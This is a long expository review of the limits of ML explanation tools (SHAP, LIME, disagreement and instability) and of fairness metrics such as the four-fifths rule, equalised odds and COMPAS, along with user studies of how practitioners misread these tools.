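The range reveals the marker immediately. The typical range is worse at revealing it than the usual chart, because it leaves out the only people the marker harms.

Okeson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, began in 2020 by interviewing ten developers who had used explanation tools. All ten had used charts of mean absolute values in their work, and some already knew that these charts understate rare but powerful features. The researchers found the same problem in a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. Capital gains had the third-longest bar but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much shorter bar but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses rose from eighth place by mean absolute value to second by range, because a few people had extremely large ones.

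Seven of the developers then examined a model with the usual chart, and afterwards with four rankings side by side. They became less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped. Five used the differences between rankings to look for odd behaviour or to start debugging. One found patients with an implausibly low recorded diastolic blood pressure, below 20. Everyone saw the usual chart first, so some of the change may have come from looking at the model a second time. Seven people are also too few to show how common the change would be. The participants also worried that comparing several charts would take too long.

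A chart that shows only the size of each contribution also hides its direction. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model from 32,581 loan applications. Income had the third-longest bar, but it raised the predicted risk for roughly half of the applicants they examined and lowered it for the others; the more common direction accounted for only 53%. A manager who saw the long bar and assumed that a higher income always helps would have misunderstood the model.

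A very short bar can be just as misleading. In the same model, a previous default ranked 16th of 17 features, although it was among the strongest predictors in a simpler model of the same data. The complex model relied instead on the lender's loan grade, which Pratama and Tseng say already reflects past defaults. A reviewer checking whether the system penalises people for an old default would find almost nothing on the chart.

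Some systems then use a language model to turn the numbers into sentences. Pratama and Tseng tested this with Microsoft's phi-2, a small model, on an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The size of the loan contributed by far the most to the prediction, but phi-2's explanation left it out. The explanation instead attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the predicted risk. This is a single case, and a stronger language model would probably make fewer such mistakes. Pratama and Tseng point out that software could have caught the errors by checking each sentence against the numbers.

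### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 had often seen two explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Almost none minded that the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

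The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model trained on criminal justice records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs gave the same position to fewer than a tenth of the top words. But on photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the parts of the image almost identically. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, data scientists either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

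Explanation methods still disagreed four years later. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three, and home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. Part of the gap may come from the samples, since Pratama and Tseng ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50. *GRANITE* (2026) also reports frequent contradictions and attributes them to how methods treat interacting and correlated features.

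SHAP can give different explanations for the same prediction when it is run more than once. Exact calculation is usually too slow, so the software fills in absent features from a sample of people, often about 100. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the person fixed and drew a new sample for each of five runs. On a large credit dataset, with one type of neural network, the top-ranked feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first about 96% of the time. Confident predictions didn't reliably have stable explanations. In one example, the model confidently rejected an applicant, and two runs produced three main reasons each, with none in common.

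A lender can make the explanations more stable by replacing the random sample with a few typical profiles. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the top features then often differed from those that SHAP gave using all the training data. They recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread, which can be slow. In one of their set-ups, a single run explaining predictions for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor, and five runs took five times as long.

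Other tests are more reassuring. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the strongest and weakest predictors kept fairly steady ranks across different models of credit card default in Taiwan, while the ranks of other predictors shifted. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping ages into bands barely changed the order of features. For LIME, it changed the order less than simply running LIME again did. A lender can probably trust a feature that stays at the top through repeated runs more than one that is sometimes third and sometimes sixth.

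*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that methods often disagree because they calculate different things, and that no method is free of assumptions. The split of 5 and 0 and the split of 2.5 and 2.5 are both correct answers to different questions. Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes such numbers to state the assumptions behind them, using a ten-item checklist. That would help with a comparison of LIME and SHAP, but not with the repeated runs, where the lender asked the same question twice.

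Some explanations would disagree even if they were calculated perfectly. The formulas 10 × x1, 10 × x2 and 5 × x1 + 5 × x2 give everyone in the earlier example the same score, so training could produce any of them. With independent draws, SHAP would explain each formula differently, and each explanation would be faithful to its own model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that real models of different types can agree on their predictions while SHAP explains them differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are closely related, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

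Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of how faithful an explanation is to the model also give conflicting results, so they may not settle disputes between explanations. One common test keeps only the features the explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another removes those features and checks whether the prediction changes. Suppose a model rejects anyone with a default or a bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the default passes the first test, because the default is enough for a rejection, but fails the second, because the model still rejects the applicant for the bankruptcy.

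Researchers also differ on what to do when explanation methods disagree. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a useful clue to how a model behaves and offers charts for exploring it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which includes work done at the AI company Arthur, proposes training models so that the methods agree about them. Customers would see fewer contradictions, but agreement wouldn't show that the explanations were right, and analysts would lose a warning sign.

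### Interpretable models or explanations afterwards

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that companies making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules or a points system, instead of explaining complex ones with these methods. She reasoned that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because if it were always right, the company could use it in place of the model. She also rejected the common belief that simple models are necessarily less accurate. With tables of meaningful features, such as credit records, she thought careful work would usually produce a simple model about as good as a complex one. Research supports her case by showing that a company can make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

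Lundberg and Lee accept part of this, writing that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They developed SHAP because complex models are often more accurate on large datasets. Pratama and Tseng's results seem to support them. At the thresholds they chose, their complex model wrongly flagged 40 of 5,095 good borrowers as likely to default, while logistic regression, a standard simple model, flagged 570. The complex model also missed fewer actual defaults, 364 compared with 473. A lender would be reluctant to give up that accuracy, which also benefits the 530 additional good borrowers whom the simple model would have turned away.

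But logistic regression is a weak baseline. It gives each feature one fixed weight, so it can't represent a risk that is high for the youngest and oldest borrowers and low for those in between. A generalised additive model can, because it fits a separate curve for each feature, and people can still inspect every curve. Pratama and Tseng didn't test one, so their figures don't show that a lender needs a model it can't inspect.

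Defenders of post-hoc methods also question how much people gain from a model that is simple in principle. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that nobody can follow a linear model with hundreds or thousands of important features. In their experiments, non-experts used LIME to choose the better of two models and to improve a bad one by removing misleading words. A method that works on any model also lets a company compare candidate models in the same way. A short list of rules can seldom realistically replace a model for photographs or free text, and a company that bought its model from a vendor usually cannot rebuild it.

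An interpretable model doesn't remove the problem of related features either. Anyone can see that the formula 10 × x1 doesn't include the overdraft. But the lender could just as easily have ended up with 5 × x1 + 5 × x2, and given the same applicant two reasons for the same score. Its explanation would at least be accurate about the model it used, which is what the American rules on loan denials require.

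Rudin's argument is strongest for those denial letters, because the applicant sees only the stated reasons and has no model to check them against. It is weaker for debugging, where an engineer misled by a SHAP value loses some time and then runs another test. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. A lender with a few dozen columns of credit data doesn't have to settle the general argument, because it can train an additive model alongside the complex one and count how many decisions would change.

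## What fairness tools measure and what a single ratio leaves out

Explanation tools describe how a model reached one decision, while fairness tools compare a model's decisions about groups of people, usually by calculating a percentage for each group. There are many percentages to choose from, and a model can pass one comparison while badly failing another.

### Four measures applied to the same decisions

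Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for jobs, and 60 in each group are qualified. The employer's model picks 50 from group A, of whom 48 are qualified, and 40 from group B, of whom 30 are qualified. The employer hires everyone the model picks.

*Demographic parity* requires the same selection rate in both groups. If Ŷ = 1 means that the model picks someone and G is the person's group, the requirement is:

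P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The *impact ratio* uses the same two rates, but divides one by the other, with the higher rate at the bottom:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A)

Neither measure takes account of who was qualified. *Equal opportunity* does, because it compares only the qualified applicants (Y = 1):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

*Equalised odds* requires this and also the same equation for the unqualified applicants (Y = 0). The example gives these results:

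| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, for demographic parity | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Impact ratio | | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 |
| Qualified applicants hired, for equal opportunity | 48 of 60 (80%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Unqualified applicants hired, also needed for equalised odds | 2 of 40 (5%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

A selection-rate ratio of 0.8 just meets the four-fifths rule. Yet a qualified applicant from group B has a 50% chance of a job, compared with 80% for one from group A. The model is much worse at telling good applicants from weak ones in group B. Hardt and colleagues noted that this can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few people from one group.

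If the employer hired 10 more unqualified applicants from group B, the ratio would be a perfect 1.0, but the 30 qualified people it had turned away would still not be hired.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the software counts, as Watkins and colleagues point out. Suppose a bank's fraud check clears 98% of customers in one group and 90% in another. The ratio of those rates is 0.92, which passes comfortably. But the bank blocks 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so customers in the second group are five times as likely to lose access to their money.

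### The same ratio with more applicants

If each group had 10,000 applicants and the selection rates stayed the same, the employer would hire 5,000 people from group A and 4,000 from group B. The ratio would still be 0.8, but group B would have 1,000 fewer hires than group A instead of 10 fewer.

The larger gap is also much harder to explain by chance. With 100 applicants per group, a gap of 10 percentage points is about 1.4 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation). Even if the model treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one in six hiring rounds. With 10,000 applicants per group, the gap is about 14 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. A dashboard that shows only the ratio would look the same in both cases.

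With very few applicants, a single selection can determine whether an employer meets the ratio's threshold. In an example from *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), an employer selects the CVs of four out of ten men and three out of ten women. The ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold, but selecting one more woman would have raised it to 1.0.

### Why a model can't pass every test

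Even a good model usually can't satisfy all these measures if the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people who are qualified, will repay a loan or will commit another crime.

If p is a group's base rate, its selection rate is:

p × (share of qualified people selected) + (1 − p) × (share of unqualified people selected)

Equalised odds requires a model to select the same share of qualified people in each group, and the same share of unqualified people. If the proportion of qualified people differs between the groups, their selection rates must differ too, unless the model selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants are qualified in one group and 30 of 100 in the other. An employer that hires exactly the qualified people satisfies equalised odds, but its impact ratio is 0.5 (30% divided by 60%).

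A similar conflict caused a public argument in 2016 about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

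Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, using this equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk, PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk. In ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the base rate p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so p / (1 − p) is about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, FPR has to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Moving the cut-off for "high-risk" can't make all three rates equal across the groups.

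Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions for scores that estimate a probability. First, among people with a score of, say, 30%, about 30% of each group should have the predicted outcome. Second, people who have that outcome should get the same average score in both groups. Third, people who don't have it should also get the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if every case can be predicted perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if the data are close to one of those exceptions. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as software, and Kleinberg and his co-authors did not recommend which condition to give up.

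The choice depends partly on what happens to people after the model scores them. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. Someone wrongly scored as high risk then gets extra support, whereas in sentencing the same error could lead to a longer prison term.

A company that wants to look fair can also use the theorem as an excuse. An imperfect model will often pass some fairness tests and fail others, so an analyst who has run dozens can report only the ones it passed. Putman, Lewis and Rudoler call this "fairness washing" in *How is fairness measured in practice?* and cite a growing concern that the large toolkits make it easier. A company can avoid the suspicion by choosing its measure and writing down the reason before it sees any results.

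But the theorem does not justify the gap between 80% and 50% in the hiring example, because both groups have a base rate of 60%. It is mathematically possible for a model to hire 48 qualified people from each group, so the gap is a fault that someone could try to fix.

### From a regulator's screen to a software default

The 0.8 figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to enforce employment discrimination law. Watkins and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as a tool that regulators with limited resources use out of court. An agency that can't investigate every employer needs a quick way to decide which ones deserve a closer look.

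The paragraph that contains the rule also lists exceptions in both directions. A gap small enough to satisfy the rule can still count as adverse impact (the guidelines' term for disparate impact) if it is significant both statistically and in practice. The employer with 10,000 applicants per group could therefore be found to have adverse impact at a ratio of exactly 0.8. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. The agency can then look at results over a longer period or at the same test in use elsewhere.

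Another exception covers employers that discourage some people from applying. In the hiring example, suppose an off-putting advertisement had kept 20 of the rejected group B applicants from applying. The selection rate for group B would be 40 out of 80, or 50%, and the ratio would rise to 1.0 with no additional hires. A fairness tool that starts from a file of applicants has no record of the people who never applied.

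In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) turned the rule into a formula and acknowledged what it left out. They noted that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that an employer can justify a disparity by business necessity, and that their definition ignores statistical significance. The formula also differs from the guidelines at the cutoff. The guidelines treat a ratio *below* four-fifths as evidence, while the formula also counts a ratio of exactly 0.8, so the hiring example passes under the guidelines but fails under the formula.

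Feldman and colleagues had a more ambitious use for the formula than a dashboard figure. They proposed testing a company's data, because outsiders often can't examine its algorithm. The test is to try to predict each person's group from the other columns. If no program can do this well enough, no model that uses those columns can produce a ratio of 0.8 or less. Even very weak clues can make the data fail. When a model selects 40% of the minority group, as in the hiring example, the data fail if a program can guess people's groups with an average error of 45%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

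Many toolkits adopted the ratio along with a technique from the same paper for altering data until the disparity disappears. By February 2022, six of the seven toolkits and products that Watkins and colleagues examined suggested a threshold of 80%. The documentation for Audit-AI, from the hiring-software company pymetrics, described a ratio above 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. An IBM tutorial applied the threshold to medical spending data, and a product from FairPlay AI applied it to mortgages. The 1978 guidelines cover only employment decisions, and they exclude the laws on age and disability discrimination, so even a tool that applies 0.8 to older job applicants goes beyond them.

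Watkins and colleagues counted roughly 675,000 downloads of the four open-source packages, and about 392,000 of those were of Fairlearn, the toolkit without a threshold. Many data scientists evidently worked without a built-in threshold or found one elsewhere.

### Why 0.8 is not the legal test

Watkins and colleagues argue that in court, a selection ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. The steps a finding does require are hard to automate. For example, if a fire department hires too few women in Brooklyn, someone must decide whether to compare its hires with women in Brooklyn or in all of New York City. Some claims have failed because the comparison population was too broad.

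Different statistical tests can also give different results. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one side's expert used a chi-square test and found a significant disparity, while the other side's used Fisher's exact test and found none. The person suing must link the disparity to a particular practice, which the employer can then defend as a business need. In lending, a regulator may ask the bank to show that a less discriminatory model would not have served it well enough. If the bank finds one that would, it must use that model and then assess it too.

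A data scientist can help with the statistics but can't settle the rest from a table of predictions. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, puts the legal question more simply in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Under the Civil Rights Act, she writes, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. In the hiring example, the model does this rather badly for group B, which the employer would learn from the equal opportunity figures but not from the ratio.

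Watkins and colleagues deliberately left out how regulators use the rule, so their argument doesn't show that the ratio is pointless. An employer expecting a visit from a federal agency had good reason to calculate it. But the confusion they warned about persists in *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024), which says the rule "requires" a minority's selection rate to be at least 80% of the majority's.

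The rule's standing with regulators is now also in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the employment discrimination law. It objects that the guidelines pressure employers to make decisions by race. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have replied that the opinion misdescribes how disparate impact cases work, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, presumably the Uniform Guidelines.

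National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not change the statute or prevent private and state-law claims. If federal agencies abandon the rule, the 0.8 default in employers' software would match a screen that no federal agency applies. Employers will still face lawsuits in which judges prefer significance tests and ask about business necessity.

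### Which warnings reached the products

IBM and Microsoft both published limits for their toolkits, and IBM cautioned about relying on a single metric. *Who Cares About Fairness* (Biedma Nunez, 2022) summarises two other limits. IBM intended its toolkit for problems where people have already settled what the protected attribute and the outcome are, and Microsoft stated that Fairlearn could not reduce stereotyping, denigration or problems of representation. For example, an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman hasn't selected or rejected anyone, so there are no selection rates to compare.

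The AutoAI instructions described earlier omit IBM's caution about single metrics, while Microsoft's cloud instructions for Fairlearn kept a warning. AutoAI suggests which columns are sensitive, which is convenient but encourages users to let software make a choice that IBM's researchers expected people to have made already.

A company may also include a warning in one document and omit it from another. H2O.ai, which sells machine learning software, published a paper acknowledging that the 80% threshold may not be relevant to measures other than the impact ratio. Watkins and colleagues found that a blog post from the same company recommended "Disparate Impact Analysis" for a wide variety of compliance work, "especially around intentional discrimination". Disparate impact law is about unintentional discrimination, so a customer who read only the post would have misunderstood what the impact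 ratio was for.

These omissions matter because demographic parity sounds right to people when they first hear of it. When Biedma Nunez described it to practitioners who did not know it, all of them thought it was a good indicator of fairness, and all changed their minds after hearing examples of its limits.

### What a simple ratio is good for

The hiring example assumes that the employer knows which rejected applicants were qualified, but real employers seldom find out. Equal opportunity and equalised odds both need that information, while the impact ratio needs only each applicant's group and whether they got through. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders often have to rely on outcomes because companies don't publish their models or training data. For a regulator, a journalist or a company that bought its model from a vendor, a ratio may be the only measure available.

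Errors in the data on who is qualified can also hide discrimination. Suppose an employer trains its model on old performance reviews, and past managers marked down good workers from group B. A model that copied those reviews perfectly would satisfy equal opportunity, because the software would count the underrated workers as unqualified. The impact ratio would still fall. Feldman and colleagues similarly say that a less accurate model may be preferable if the more accurate one got its accuracy by reproducing past discrimination.

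A ratio is also useful alongside a significance test because it measures the size of a gap. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ by more than four standard errors, so the gap is almost certainly real. But the ratio is 0.98, and most people would consider other problems more urgent. A model that picks 50% of one group and 10% of another has a ratio of 0.2, a gap large enough to investigate before settling on a theory of fairness.

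Because the ratio is easy to calculate, a company can repeat the calculation every month or compare several vendors before it buys, and New York City can require employers to publish the results. Requiring a ratio also forces a company to keep the records behind it. Under the 1978 guidelines, if an employer failed to keep those records and a group was underrepresented in its workforce, the agencies could infer that its selection process had an adverse impact on that group.

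A company can calculate the same figures for the recruiters or loan officers a model would replace. Comparing them with the model's figures would show whether the model is an improvement, which a pass mark of 0.8 can't do. Researchers rarely make this comparison. Of the 312 studies that Putman and colleagues analysed, 275 compared one algorithm with another and only eight compared an algorithm with people doing the same task.

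## Observed use: practitioners working with explanation and fairness tools

A careful data scientist could work around many of the limits described so far by checking a strange chart against the data, or by choosing a fairness measure that suits the decision. Since 2020, researchers have studied whether practitioners do this by watching them use the tools. Most of those observed could operate the tools, but many accepted results that should have worried them.

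### Faults planted in a census dataset

Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether explanation tools help data scientists find ordinary faults in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built those problems into a study that used 1994 US census records and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year.

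Eleven data scientists took part. Six worked with a generalised additive model, which shows a readable curve for each feature, and five with SHAP charts of a more complex model. Everyone had a printed tutorial. The researchers asked about each problem in turn and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion and any call for more testing.

| Problem | How the researchers introduced it | Who noticed |
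|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three labels for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included two columns that both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands | Grouped weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
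| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model from 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants did well on the last two problems, which an experienced person could probably spot without a chart. They noticed the four faults in the data itself 11 times out of a possible 44. They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

The age fault shows how participants reasoned. The false ages taught the model that 38-year-olds tend to be rich, so the software's chart showed a spike at 38. Two participants explained the fault away. One admitted not knowing what caused the spike but decided that it made sense because "the explanation clearly shows it". Another ran a statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and reported the highest possible confidence. But the test used the same altered data, so the agreement proved very little.

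Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". But two others largely gave up on the tools. One of them couldn't work out how SHAP calculated its values, noticed that the charts used different scales, and wanted to go back and check every earlier answer.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using fixed images of the same charts. About half saw versions in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were about as likely as the others to find the explanation reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% rated the model's readiness low, and another 14.2% were neutral.

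When asked about the score axis on a chart explaining one prediction, 5.6% of participants described it accurately and 54.6% did not understand it at all. A common mistake was to take the score for the model's prediction. People with more machine learning experience generally read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. However, one participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw nothing wrong with a sabotaged chart.

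Survey respondents read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's, and they were more suspicious of the model when the additive charts were sabotaged than when SHAP's were. This supports Rudin's case for models that people can inspect directly, but the support is limited because most respondents misunderstood the score axis.

### Ready-made charts compared with writing code

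The 2020 study had no group working without the tools, so it couldn't show whether the tools helped or hurt. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They gave 119 practitioners a version of the census data that included the false ages and the duplicate education columns, and asked them five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One group got a model without ready-made explanations, two groups got fixed charts, and two got interactive dashboards from Microsoft and Google.

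| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Effort (1 to 7) | Hints used, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 minutes | 59% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Additive model charts | 3.9 minutes | 44% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 minutes | 42% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 minutes | 41% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 4.6 minutes | 42% | 4.7 | 3.5 |

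The researchers explain the results by *bounded rationality*, the idea that people have limited time and attention and so stop at the first answer that seems good enough. Users of the interactive dashboards found them tiring and were no more accurate than people who looked at fixed charts, although the researchers had expected interactive features to make people think harder.

The people with explanation tools did only slightly better than random guessing, which would have scored 40% because two of the five options for each question counted as correct.

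This also makes the proposed explanation harder to confirm. Three of the five options were plausible by design, so someone guessing at random would choose a plausible one 60% of the time. People with tools did so in 280 of 470 answers, which is also 60%. These totals therefore don't show whether people settled for a plausible answer or guessed. Participants' comments fit the first account better, since some who used fixed charts said the charts agreed with what "common sense would suggest".

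The group without ready-made explanations could still get explanations by opening a hint or writing code to make their own charts, and they had links to relevant software. They read more documentation and wrote more code than the others. So the experiment suggests that people learn more when they have to do some of the work, not that they understand a model better with no explanation. How much more they learn is uncertain, because times in this group varied enormously and everyone received $25 however well they answered.

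People who answered more accurately tended to be less confident, and those who found their set-up easier to use put in less effort. A company that chooses an explanation product by asking staff whether they like it could therefore pick one that teaches them less. Kaur and colleagues recommend designs that demand moderate effort. The side-by-side rankings that Okeson and colleagues tested are an example.

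### First encounters with fairness toolkits

Fairness toolkits leave more to users' judgement, because they have to decide which groups and which measure matter. *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), by Richardson and colleagues, describes 20 practitioners who used toolkit results to make decisions in a simulated scenario. The toolkits strongly influenced their decisions, but the practitioners found much to improve in how results were presented. The researchers turned this feedback into a rubric for judging future toolkits. A strong influence is only good if the results suit the problem. The researchers had prepared the results in advance, so the study couldn't show whether practitioners would have produced suitable ones themselves.

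Deng and colleagues asked practitioners to try two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. All 11 who finished the study had met fairness problems in their jobs, but none had used such a toolkit. Before the interview, each built a model that predicted pupils' performance from Portuguese school records, to help teachers decide who should get extra tutoring. They then explored the toolkits while thinking aloud.

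Nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven asked whether other columns might reveal the same information, which the test from Feldman and colleagues checks.

The toolkits also changed the problem some people were trying to solve. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, but five of them switched to predicting a category after seeing that the toolkits supported categories better. Only two participants objected to letting the software influence this choice. The switch could matter a lot to a school, because teachers can use predicted grades to rank pupils and start with those who need most help, while a yes-or-no prediction requires somebody to choose a cut-off, and pupils on either side of it may be almost identical.

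Most participants copied code from the tutorials, which had been written for a different setting. Only one tried to reason about what a particular fairness measure or sensitive feature would imply for the pupils. Yet several knew that the right analysis depended on the setting, and had said earlier that they would want to consult education or legal experts.

### Before and after a tutorial

In a study at Delft University of Technology, *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners to see what a toolkit changes. The 20 who already knew Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The other ten, who were new to the toolkits, did the same task, took a tutorial on one toolkit, and then planned a second model to predict how much medical care people would use.

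Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not readily think about fairness. Afterwards, they talked about unfair results, compared fairness measures with accuracy, and suggested ways to reduce the differences between groups. One realised that bias could arise throughout a project, not only in the dataset. People who already used a toolkit said that it saved time and helped them explain fairness to colleagues who don't write code.

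The researchers found no evidence that the toolkits made practitioners more or less likely to raise questions about other kinds of harm. For instance, a hospital might have good reasons not to make such a prediction at all, or the data might invade patients' privacy.

Many participants also took the toolkits at face value, running every available measure without considering what each one meant or approving a model once certain numbers looked acceptable. Six of the ten newcomers did this, as did four of the nine people with some fairness experience and two of the 11 most experienced. This is the "checkbox culture" in the paper's title. More than half of the experienced practitioners worried about it themselves, and one said that fairness was "just a small checkbox" for many companies.

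How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter as much as how long they had worked on it. The ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines all chose measures to suit the case. Half of those who had learned mainly from the code looked at every measure without thinking about what it meant. Four people had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits, but they did not mention any harms in the interview. Some people with long experience of machine learning but no fairness training still checked results for different groups, because they were used to looking for weak spots in a model.

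The newcomers' improvement may not be entirely due to the toolkit. They had already spent part of the interview answering questions about harm, and one said that this discussion had changed his view more than the software had. No comparison group did both tasks without the tutorial. The participants were also unpaid volunteers, many of whom wanted to learn about the subject, so they were probably more receptive than a typical employee.

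Balayn and colleagues suggest adding pop-up warnings and training to the toolkits, but expect difficulties because practitioners did not always take notice of the warnings already in Fairlearn. Keeping a researcher's caveats in the software, as Fairlearn's maintainers have done, is therefore not enough to make people act on them. Two of the Delft researchers, Balayn and Gadiraju (2025), returned to developers' concerns and practices in *Harmful Impacts of ML*. They compare their new findings with earlier ones on fairness and conclude that problems of design, method and governance remain unsolved.

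### What a short task can and cannot show

Artificial tasks are useful because the researchers know the right answer. When a company's data scientist approves a model, nobody may know whether it has a fault. Kaur and colleagues knew that the ages were false, so they could be certain that seven people had missed the error. Even a small study can therefore show that trained people with a tutorial at hand can look at a fault and accept it.

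Small studies are much worse at showing how common this is. If the 11 participants had been a random sample, 4 out of 11 would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 65% of data scientists noticing the false ages. But they all volunteered through a mailing list at one company, so the sample wasn't random.

The artificial setting could make people look worse at this than they would be at work. Participants had little time, had often never used the tool before, and lost nothing if they were wrong, whereas a bank's analyst may know the data well and have a colleague who checks the work. But the setting could also make them look better, because the researchers asked specifically about the relationship between age and income, which pointed participants towards the fault. At work, an analyst would have to think of that question first, possibly with a launch date approaching.

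A short task also can't show what happens over months, or whether anyone with authority acts on a result. The participants used versions of the tools from several years ago, so the exact scores may not apply to a product its vendor has since redesigned, but the tendency to accept a neat chart is likely to persist across versions.

### Traces of use in public code

Software projects show how developers use tools when researchers aren't observing them. *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, an October 2025 study by Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that used any of seven fairness toolkits. The researchers sorted the 1,096 candidates by hand and found that 275 reproduced experiments from research papers and 258 were teaching or academic material. Only 31 seemed to be practical machine learning projects, and 20 remained after the researchers removed copies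 and projects that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation.

Even 20 may be too many, because some of the projects may be student work. Two have IE7374 in their names, which looks like a university course number. Eight began between September and November 2024 and stopped in mid-December, as student projects tend to do.

In the latest versions of the 20 projects, the researchers counted 106 places where the code used a toolkit function. Of these, 99 were for measuring or displaying bias and seven were for reducing it. Fairlearn's measures accounted for 50 of the 106. Developers usually added the measures early and then left them alone. They added functions for reducing bias in only four projects, generally a year or more later, and soon removed many of them.

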